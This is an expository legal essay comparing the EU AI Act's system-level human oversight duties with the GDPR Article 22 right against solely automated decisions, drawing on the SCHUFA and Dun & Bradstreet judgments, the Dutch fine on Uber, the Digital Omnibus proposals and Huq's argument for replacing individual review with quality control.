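# Can system-level human oversight of AI replace individual rights against automated decisions?

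## Two kinds of legal safeguard, and what it would mean to replace one with the other

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. The laws that regulate it protect people in two main ways. Some impose system-level oversight, a legal duty to have competent people monitor, correct or stop an AI system as a whole, whether or not anyone complains. Others provide decision-level safeguards, which apply to a single decision about one person, such as human review, an explanation or a right to contest the outcome. The European Union has both. Its AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of certain AI systems, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 gives individuals a right against decisions that software makes alone. Because both allow a person to check a machine, one might seem able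 to replace the other.

### A refused loan

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the case of OQ, a woman denied a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave the lender negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in October 2018, lost in June 2020, and appealed to a German court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

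In December 2023 the Court held that assigning a score can itself be a decision (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), the condition is that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. So five years after her complaint, OQ learned which rule could apply to scores like hers, but the Court was never asked to decide whether the lender should have given her the money.

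In a simpler version of her case, a bank buys a scoring system from a software company, and the software refuses an online application without anyone looking at it.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness, so the Act's strictest duties apply to them. Those duties fall on the provider, which develops or markets the system, and the deployer, which uses it and in this case is the bank. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to build the system so that people can monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for the job. If the bank has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend the system and tell the provider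 and the authorities. If the software misreads irregular income and marks down the self-employed, overseers who notice can have the fault corrected, which benefits later applicants. But neither article obliges the bank to reconsider a refusal it has already sent.

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies to individual decisions like that refusal. It covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A decision is solely automated if no human has a meaningful part in it, and a clerk who routinely approves every score does not count. The bank may use such software if a contract requires it or the applicant has explicitly consented, but she can then give her side of the story, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. The reviewer may find that her income was irregular for a good reason and reverse the refusal, but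 the software will still score the next self-employed applicant as it did before.

The two protections also apply from different dates. The oversight duty does not yet apply to the bank. It starts on 2 December 2027 for systems of this type, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and a newer directive on consumer credit goes further. According to the European Parliament's summary, consumers should have a right to human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing, so a bank could not avoid the right by having a person sign off at the end. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

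### Five points of comparison

| | System-level oversight (AI Act) | Decision-level safeguard (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The working of the scoring system across all applicants | The decision about one applicant |
| Who owes the duty | The provider and the deployer | The controller, meaning the body that determines why and how to use the personal data |
| Who can invoke it | Nobody needs to; public authorities enforce it | The person whom the decision affects |
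| When it acts | From design onwards, for as long as the system is in use | Before the decision becomes final, or afterwards on request |
| What remedy follows | Correction, suspension or withdrawal of the system | Reconsideration of that one decision |

The table distinguishes what each regime protects more sharply than the law does. An overseer under Article 14 must be able to reverse the system's output "in any particular situation", which includes a single refusal. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight broadly enough to include both monitoring a system's operation and evaluating its decisions. A bank employee who reads every refusal before it goes out would be doing both. At the other extreme, In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* describes software that decides on pay rises, with an overseer who checks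 only that the overall pattern keeps to a defined level of parity and never looks at individual rises. Both arrangements are forms of oversight, but they differ from Article 22 because the person affected cannot require the overseer to act.

Under both the AI Act and the GDPR, it can be unclear who owes the duty. The In Principle article points out that the AI Act specifies whom deployers must choose as overseers but does not expressly require deployers to exercise oversight. The article concludes that the duty exists anyway, partly because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which must cover oversight. Under the GDPR, OQ's case shows how dividing the work between two companies could leave a person without an explanation. The German court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to her the logic behind the score,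 and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information.

Scholars also disagree about who can invoke Article 22, or whether anyone has to. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, explain that the article can be read as a right that a person must exercise or as a prohibition that binds the bank from the start. If it is a right, applicants who never complain get nothing, whereas a prohibition requires the bank to comply for everyone, so Article 22 begins to resemble a system-level duty in this one respect. The EU's data protection authorities treated it as a prohibition in their guidelines, and so does Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. Levitina infers that a human must review the outcome before it becomes final unless an exception applies, and that under the contract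 and consent exceptions, review comes afterwards and on request.

Neither regime's remedies guarantee anyone a loan. The strongest system-level remedy is the national market surveillance authority's power to order a non-compliant and risky system off the market. The individual remedy can be quite weak. Bygrave (2000) wrote in *Minding the machine* that, under Article 22's predecessor, a successful objection obliged the organisation only to review its criteria critically, not to change them. Levitina adds that people have no influence over the quality of the human reviewer they get.

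### Three questions inside the word "substitute"

People who ask whether one regime can replace the other may be asking about the law, its effects or what a legislature should do. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

The legal question is whether complying with one law satisfies the other. Statutes and courts settle it, and some statutes state the answer explicitly. Article 26 of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, treats a bank's duty to monitor its AI system as fulfilled if the bank complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk systems, but only so far as EU law does not already provide that right elsewhere. The first clause lets one set of organisational duties stand in for another, and the second gives way to other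 individual rights to an explanation, so neither replaces an individual right with an organisational duty.

The functional question is whether one safeguard gives people the same protection as the other. The answer depends on facts, such as how many wrongful refusals each one prevents, and on what the protection is for. Bygrave traces the individual right to several concerns, of which error is only one. The European Commission's 1990 proposal for the rule cited people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and the danger that institutions would decide on the basis of a "data shadow" alone. A very well monitored scoring system might make lending accurate without any individual reviews, but even a system that never made a mistake would not give applicants a say. Some disagreements about substitution are probably about the purpose of the protection, and error rates cannot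 settle those.

The policy question is whether a legislature may drop one safeguard if it keeps the other. The answer depends partly on whether the remaining safeguard would do the same job, but a legislature might accept slightly weaker protection in return for a large saving, or keep two overlapping safeguards because it does not trust either to work every time. It might also declare by statute that one duty satisfies another even though the people affected end up worse off, so that one safeguard replaces the other in law without doing the same job.

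The answers to all three questions may depend on which safeguard is replacing the other. For example, good oversight might make individual review nearly redundant in a field where individual review could never replace oversight.

### Substitutes and complements

The functional question has a more exact form. Let S stand for system-level oversight and D for a decision-level safeguard. Let V be the harm that a safeguard prevents compared with having neither, for instance the number of wrongful refusals that the bank avoids or puts right. The two are complements when

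V(S and D) > V(S) + V(D)

The inequality means that having both safeguards prevents more harm than the sum of what each prevents alone. They are substitutes when the inequality is reversed, so that having one reduces what the other adds. If the two sides are equal, each safeguard prevents the same amount of harm with or without the other.

The two safeguards are substitutes where they overlap. Once the bank's overseers have corrected the fault that marks down the self-employed, an applicant who would have won on review no longer needs a review, and adding the safeguards' separate effects would count that refusal twice. They are complements when each makes the other work better. Overseers can learn where to look for faults from a run of successful challenges by self-employed applicants. Oversight can also help reviewers, because the AI Act requires the bank to keep the system's logs for at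 least six months, and a reviewer could use those logs to work out why the software refused somebody.

Even if two safeguards are substitutes in this sense, a legislature may not be able to drop one safely, because they may overlap heavily while each still prevents some harm that the other misses. Removing the individual right would lose nothing only if V(S and D) were no greater than V(S), which is a much stronger condition than overlap. V(D) could also be negative, since Levitina warns that human oversight without checks on its quality could leave people worse off. All of these comparisons depend on what V measures. Counting wrongful refusals could easily favor one law while counting applicants who got a hearing favors the other.

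### From the French law of 1978 to the AI Act

France included versions of both kinds of safeguard in its 1978 data protection law, whose final text is the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). When a decision involved judging someone's behaviour, courts could not use an automated profile of that person as a basis for it, and public and private bodies could not use one as the only basis. Everyone also gained the right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

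The same law created a commission of seventeen members to supervise the processing systems themselves. A public body needed the commission's reasoned opinion before starting any system that a statute had not authorised. If the opinion was unfavourable, the body could go ahead only with a decree approved by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Private firms only had to file a declaration, though the commission could inspect them on site. The AI Act's oversight differs from this supervision by an outside regulator because it requires companies to supply people to watch their own software.

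Few countries copied the French rule on individual decisions before the EU took it up; Bygrave names Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992. In its 1992 draft of what became the Data Protection Directive, the European Commission said that a bank could approve loans on an automatic score alone, but that after a negative score it had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by postponing its answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Article 15 of the directive, adopted in 1995, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave compared it to a house of cards because the right applied only if four separate conditions were all met. Countries were also free to implement it differently. Norway gave individuals a right to exercise, while Belgium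 enacted a prohibition, and the same difference later became an argument over how to read Article 22.

Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 of the directive. The new article mentioned profiling explicitly and added consent as a ground for automated decisions. It also strengthened the minimum safeguards. The directive's only example of a safeguard was arrangements for people to put their point of view, and the GDPR added human intervention and a right to contest the decision.

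The AI Act's oversight rule has a different origin. The In Principle article traces it to ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had set up. Respect for human autonomy was one of the guidelines' principles. They described three degrees of human control: taking part in each decision, monitoring the process as it runs, and deciding only when and how to use the system. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU's legislators signed it in June 2024. Article 14 places its main duty on the companies that build high-risk systems. Article 22 applies to those companies only if, like SCHUFA, they also make decisions about people.

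## The EU's two regimes side by side: does complying with one satisfy the other?

Formally, complying with the AI Act does not by itself satisfy the GDPR. Article 2(7) of the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from narrow exceptions that let organisations use personal data for purposes such as correcting bias. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, confirms that people keep all their data protection rights, including those on solely automated decisions. Article 26 adds that a deployer's duty to appoint human overseers does not displace its other duties under EU or national law. So a bank that has broken Article 22 of the GDPR cannot defend itself by proving it complied with the AI Act.

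A bank that complies with the AI Act might still have an indirect defence. Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone, and an overseer is a person. If appointing an overseer were enough to stop a decision from being solely automated, every bank that complied with the AI Act would escape Article 22, and the individual right would still exist but apply to almost no decisions. Whether that happens depends on what each law requires the human to do.

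### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 lets a provider build human oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The overseers must be able to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system. They must also be able to understand its capabilities and limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it.

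The provider has to enable all this only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A provider of credit-scoring software could probably comply by supplying a dashboard of refusal rates, a manual that explains the scores and warns about automation bias, an override function and a stop button. The bank's overseer could then reverse any refusal, but Article 14 does not require the overseer to review individual refusals.

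Article 26 requires the bank to appoint overseers and to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The Act sets no minimum number of overseers, so in principle one well-trained employee could be responsible for tens of thousands of refusals a year.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that only the provider has an express duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, even though the deployer controls some of its causes, such as workload and working conditions. They think it plausible to read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty. They also see a considerable risk that providers will think they can meet their own duty just by giving notice, perhaps with a paragraph in the manual. In their view, that would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

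The Act comes closest to a decision-level safeguard in Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This check happens in every case, but the person identified cannot demand it. It also covers only the identification. If a stadium lawfully used face recognition to enforce its bans, two stewards could confirm that a man at the gate matches a photograph, and the software could then turn him away under a rule that neither steward has considered. EU or national law can also waive the check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

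### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

Two articles near the end of the Act give rights to individuals. Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to think somebody has infringed the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be the person affected, so a charity or a competitor could complain about the bank's scoring system. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the Act does not oblige it to resolve the complainant's own case. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights. A data protection authority must investigate a complaint as far as is appropriate and report back, and the complainant can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

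Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

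Unlike Article 22, Article 86 is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. An applicant refused by a loan officer who used a score can therefore ask for an explanation, even though Article 22 might not protect them. But Article 86 gives no right to have anyone reconsider the refusal. If the explanation reveals a mistake, the applicant has to seek a remedy under another law.

### When Article 22 applies

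Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. If any of these conditions is missing, the rest of the GDPR still applies.

A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it falls under an exception. The exceptions are contract, explicit consent, and authorisation by EU or national law. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must give the person at least the rights in Article 22(3) to be heard, to contest the decision and to have a human step in. An organisation can use sensitive data, such as health records, in any of these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

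A decision therefore falls outside Article 22 if a human takes a meaningful part before it is made. Software may decide alone only if a human can step in afterwards. Oddly, a bank with a real reviewer in every decision owes its applicants none of the safeguards in Article 22(3), because those apply only to solely automated decisions.

Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines, for human involvement in making a decision to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires overseers to have competence and authority, but it does not require anyone to consider the data in the particular case.

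### *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Lawyers usually call OQ's case (C-634/21) *SCHUFA*, after the company that scored her. The Court of Justice ruled that her score could itself be a decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The German court had already found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The judgment also bears on the dispute over who has to invoke Article 22, because the Court treated the article as a prohibition in principle.

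*SCHUFA* matters for substitution because the decision that counts may now happen before a loan file reaches a human reviewer. A bank therefore can't assume that putting a trained employee at the end of its lending process means no decision is solely automated.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to know. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit check suggested that the customer could not pay. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The company might meet the requirement by telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data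 had been different.

The company had also relied on trade secrets, as SCHUFA had with OQ. The Court ruled that such a company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A national law cannot deny access in every case that involves a trade secret.

The right to this explanation comes from Article 15 of the GDPR and applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where such a right does not already exist, so the two largely complement each other. Someone refused by software alone would use the GDPR, while someone refused by an employee who consulted a high-risk system would use the AI Act.

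### Where the two regimes overlap

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on the type of system, while Article 22 depends on how an organisation reached a particular decision. A decision can therefore fall under both, only the AI Act's high-risk duties, only Article 22, or neither.

| | Article 22 GDPR applies | Article 22 GDPR does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk duties apply** | A credit-scoring model refuses a loan with no human involved | Software ranks CVs, and a recruiter reads them and makes a real choice |
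| **High-risk duties do not apply** | A program with fixed rules refuses every loan applicant below a set income | A streaming service recommends a film |

The fixed-rule program falls outside the AI Act because it only carries out rules written entirely by people, and the Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from its inputs. A refusal by such a program would look the same to an applicant as a refusal by a scoring model, and the applicant could contest either, but only the model needs overseers. Some systems that do meet the Act's definition are also open to contest without needing overseers. The Act's credit-scoring category leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's software could freeze an account on suspicion of fraud without triggering the high-risk duties under that heading.

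The CV example is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Suppose 300 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 CVs that the software ranked highest. The recruiter makes a real choice among those 20, but nobody looks at the other 280. By the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the ranking is arguably an automated decision to reject them. A single use of the system would then fall under Article 22 for the 280 but not for the 20, even if an overseer monitored the ranking for bias.

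A system on the Act's list can also fall outside the top row if its provider assesses that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only checks work that a human has already finished. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exception because people may rely too heavily even on a system that is only meant to support them, and because no authority reviews the assessment in advance. The exception probably matters less for the decisions that Article 22 covers, since the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. That rule would cover most CV-ranking and credit-scoring software.

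### Whether an overseer takes a decision out of Article 22

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still be solely automated even if the provider and the deployer have done everything that Articles 14 and 26 require. On their reading of *SCHUFA*, this depends on whether the automated output was decisive for the final outcome, which a court judges by looking at the whole process of granting the loan. The court may find that the output was decisive even if the responsible employee had real power to depart from it. The AI Act, by contrast, regulates how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises oversight. Even if both are done correctly, a bank's employees could still follow the score.

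They are clearly right about an overseer who watches only the overall pattern of refusals, because that overseer satisfies the AI Act even though no human takes part in any single refusal.

A bank employee who reads every refusal before it goes out is a harder case. Laux and Ruschemeier's account of *SCHUFA* goes a little further than the judgment. The Court held that SCHUFA's score was a decision in its own right because the bank drew strongly on it, but did not hold that the bank's own refusal was automated. If the bank's employees regularly approved people with bad scores, the bank would not be drawing strongly on the scores, and the Court's reasoning would no longer apply. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on what the reviewers actually do. This still supports Laux and Ruschemeier's conclusion, because an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 whatever its reviewers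 usually do.

In 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor wrote that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Their joint opinion on the draft AI Act, which Laux and Ruschemeier cite, looks like the opposite view, but the two views are compatible. A bank could use its overseers as the reviewers who keep its decisions from being solely automated, but it would have to show that they actually reviewed the decisions.

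Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible to prove from the outside that a human made a decision. Automation bias is also hard to establish from a single case, so they suggest that experts might have to look at indirect evidence, such as timestamps showing how long each review took.

This difficulty need not hurt the person affected, because a court can make the organisation prove its case. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how four Uber drivers went to court after the company deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had reviewers, but it had not heard the drivers or shown that the reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

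Good oversight under the AI Act would help a company in Uber's position with part of this. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, and the system's logs might show when a reviewer opened a file. But the company also has to prove that someone with enough information considered the particular driver's case, and it can't do that with an appointment letter and a training record.

Compliance with Article 22 does even less to satisfy the AI Act. If a bank had an employee decide every application on its merits, Article 22 would not apply, but the bank would still have to monitor its scoring system, keep the logs and suspend the system if it became dangerous. The duties also fall on different companies. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a company that only supplies an AI system usually has no influence over the personal data its customers process with it, so it is not normally a controller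 under the GDPR.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main EU establishment is in the Netherlands, according to CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

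The new decision covers two practices. Uber temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its systems suspected of fraud, and it deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes temporarily and sometimes permanently. The authority found that no human intervened in these deactivations. It considered the effect on drivers significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money.

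Uber disputes this in Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report on the decision, dated 17 August. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, but the authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025.

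Uber said it would appeal. As Sterling notes, large fines of this kind often shrink or disappear after years of appeals, so the amount is less certain than the reasoning. If the findings are upheld, they will confirm that a company-wide policy of human review does not protect a company when no human took part in the decisions at issue.

The use of Article 22 in this case also resembled system-level control, because complaints from about 170 people led to a penalty for how Uber ran its platform over several years. But the process took six years, and a fine does not compensate anyone. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

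### What applies in December 2026

Article 22 already applies, but the AI Act's oversight duties do not yet. Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital rules. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the new dates have been law since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

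The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that bought its scoring software in 2026 and didn't change it might never have to appoint overseers for it. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

The EU did not postpone Articles 85 and 86, so they appear to have applied since August 2026. Under Article 85, people can already complain about breaches of rules that are in force, such as the Act's bans on certain practices. But the right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and the rules containing that definition do not apply yet. It seems doubtful that a refused applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

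For now, anyone arguing that the AI Act's oversight makes Article 22 unnecessary is comparing a rule in force with one that has no track record.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Another part of the Digital Omnibus, still going through the legislature, would amend the GDPR itself. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. Its wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The article would list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Those conditions would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

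That last change matters most. At present, Turki explains, an equally effective human alternative can count as evidence that automation was not necessary. Under the proposal, a human alternative would not by itself rule out the contract exception. The Commission's recital would only require an organisation to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

For a study commissioned by the European Trade Union Institute, a research centre, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. Turki reports that they concluded Uber would have been in a stronger position against the drivers it deactivated, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them. The package could also make it harder for workers to get their data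 for an employment dispute. Other Uber drivers had used data requests to obtain information that became important to their claims.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. That may be overstated, since a rule that decisions "may be based solely on automated processing only where" a condition holds still forbids all other solely automated decisions. But the change to the contract exception is a real loss, because a refused applicant would no longer have a good argument that the bank should have used a human in the first place. The applicant could still ask for a human afterwards, since the proposal leaves Article 22(3) unchanged.

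None of the proposed wording for Article 22 refers to oversight under the AI Act. The Commission was proposing amendments to both laws at the same time, but it did not suggest exempting well-supervised systems from individual review. Its proposal would weaken the individual right without replacing it with the oversight duty.

Member states were wary of the change at first. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, found that the Council's draft appeared to have dropped the amendments to the structure of Article 22. The idea returned in a softer form in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position dated 22 June. One of its recitals again describes Article 22 as a right, but adds that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could also have made. A recital guides how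 a law is interpreted but cannot override its articles. If the final law kept the present Article 22 and added only this recital, courts would have to decide how far the recital loosened the meaning of "necessary".

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). In the Parliament, a joint draft report from the civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission.

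## The case for letting system-level control replace the individual right

EU law treats system-level control and the individual right as separate safeguards, but a legislature could decide that it needs only one. The most developed argument for keeping only system-level control comes from the United States, where it began as an argument about welfare offices.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Four years later Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, argued that hearings were a poor way to protect claimants. Few people appeal, and a hearing that uncovers a mistake corrects it for one family while caseworkers go on making it for others. Mashaw wanted agencies to manage quality instead, by sampling their decisions, measuring how many were wrong, unfair or late, and dealing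 with the causes. This would also help claimants who never appeal.

Mashaw was writing about human caseworkers, but Citron (2008) applied a similar idea to software, arguing that quality control could "partially replace" the adversarial safeguards that automation makes ineffective. Huq (2020) goes further in *A Right to a Human Decision* and sees no reason to give anyone a right to have a human make a decision that a machine is suited to make.

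### The four grounds Huq considers

Huq's argument covers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on bail or welfare, but not decisions that depend on moral judgement. Huq also has to define a right to a human decision. People design and train every machine-learning system, so a right to any human involvement would always be satisfied. The right makes a difference only if it guarantees that a person looks at the case after the machine has classified it.

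Huq starts with accuracy, and thinks machines usually make fewer mistakes than people on tasks both can do. Huq cites Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, who estimated that using machine forecasts at domestic violence arraignments could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. Huq takes seriously the concern that a machine's mistakes may fall more heavily on one race or sex, but human decision-makers can spread their errors just as unequally while making more of them.

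The next ground for the individual right is that people may want to take part in decisions that affect them, even if it makes no difference to the result. Huq replies that American law seldom protects participation for its own sake. The nearest example is a criminal defendant's right to choose a lawyer, which defendants use to have somebody else speak for them. A human decision-maker also isn't always more respectful than a machine. A machine would spare welfare claimants from having to expose their problems to a stranger who may dislike them. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children might not share.

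This is probably the weakest part of the argument. Huq quotes Mashaw's later remark that losing the chance to explain ourselves "denies our self-worth". Huq also admits that he has no complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's claim on citizens' allegiance depends on their taking part as equals. If Allan is right, or if these rights serve dignity and justification as well as accuracy, as the legal scholar Margot Kaminski holds, a low error rate does not answer the objection.

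Huq spends longer on a more practical version of the same argument, that people may have information the machine lacks. Huq's example, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

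Huq answers that many legal rules allow officials to consider only a fixed set of facts, so a new reason could not change the outcome. That doesn't help with Taylor's case, because her problem was a false entry about a fact that the rules did allow. Huq also argues that if the software ignores a fact that matters, its designers should add that fact for everyone, and that reviewing cases one at a time may delay the repair. This argument might help with Taylor's case if the fault in the background check was common. Huq's main answer is that human review could produce more mistakes than it corrects.

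A third group of arguments concerns how a state ought to behave, such as whether it should give reasons for what it does or judge people on their own conduct instead of on statistics about others like them. Huq points out that the state often gives no reasons, for instance when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a machine's designers have built their reasons into it in advance. Governments already rely on statistics when they require seat belts or vaccines, so Huq sees no general objection to predicting someone's behaviour from group data.

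Huq grants that findings about the past differ from predictions. Punishment deters people only if it depends on what they did, and evidence about a group doesn't depend on what any one member did. Huq considers this a minor limit because most government uses of machine learning are predictions, and because the interest in deterrence belongs to the state. The limit seems more important than that, because an accusation of fraud is a finding about the past. Huq's reasoning therefore gives little support for dropping individual review in cases like those of the Uber drivers.

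Finally, Huq considers whether requiring a person in each case would benefit society. It might slow down a state that would otherwise use its powers too freely, guard against automation bias, or limit the power that large organisations gain from their data. Huq is sympathetic to these aims but doubts that an individual right would achieve them. Scattered individuals, many of them vulnerable to the organisation they would have to challenge, are unlikely to reduce its power. Frequent audits would guard against automation bias more reliably than individual complaints.

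### How appeals could add errors

The claim that appeals can raise the total number of errors is easiest to see with made-up figures. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100, 40 appeal. So do 200 of the 900 whom the bank was right to refuse. The reviewer reverses 75% of the wrong refusals and 20% of the right ones. The appeals therefore correct 30 mistakes and create 40 new ones, and the total rises from 100 to 110. In general, appeals increase the number of errors when

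(rightly refused people who appeal × share reversed) > (wrongly refused people who appeal × share reversed)

Small changes in the reviewer's skill can alter the result. If the reviewer mistakenly reversed only 10% of the correct refusals, that would add 20 new mistakes, and the total would fall to 90. The count also treats every mistake as equally bad. In the first version, appeals would still do more good than harm if a wrong refusal were more than a third worse than a wrong approval. Huq warns against ignoring the harm from wrong approvals, which in a bail case could be a violent crime. The balance may well be different for a small loan.

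Huq's evidence that reviewers do badly comes mostly from criminal justice. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers overrode risk scores and made the predictions less accurate.

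These judges and probation officers departed from a formula on their own initiative, not in response to an appeal. An applicant who appeals can bring a payslip or show that the file describes somebody else, and reviewers might be much better at checking a document than at improving a forecast. Huq's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt general discretion to override a score, but a weaker reason to refuse appeals based on new information. Huq's own figures also include a counterexample. In Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system, about 85% of the software's fraud findings were false, compared with about 44% when people worked with it.

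Huq also objects that some people are more likely to appeal than others. A later essay by Huq in Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, uses the example of exam grades in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled the International Baccalaureate's final tests for 175,000 students and the organisation estimated their results partly from school data. Suppose such a formula favours wealthy schools. Wealthier families are also more likely to appeal when a grade is too low, and nobody appeals against a grade that is too high. Appeals would then raise some wealthy students' grades and leave the original bias in place, so the results could end up less fair than if appeals were not allowed.

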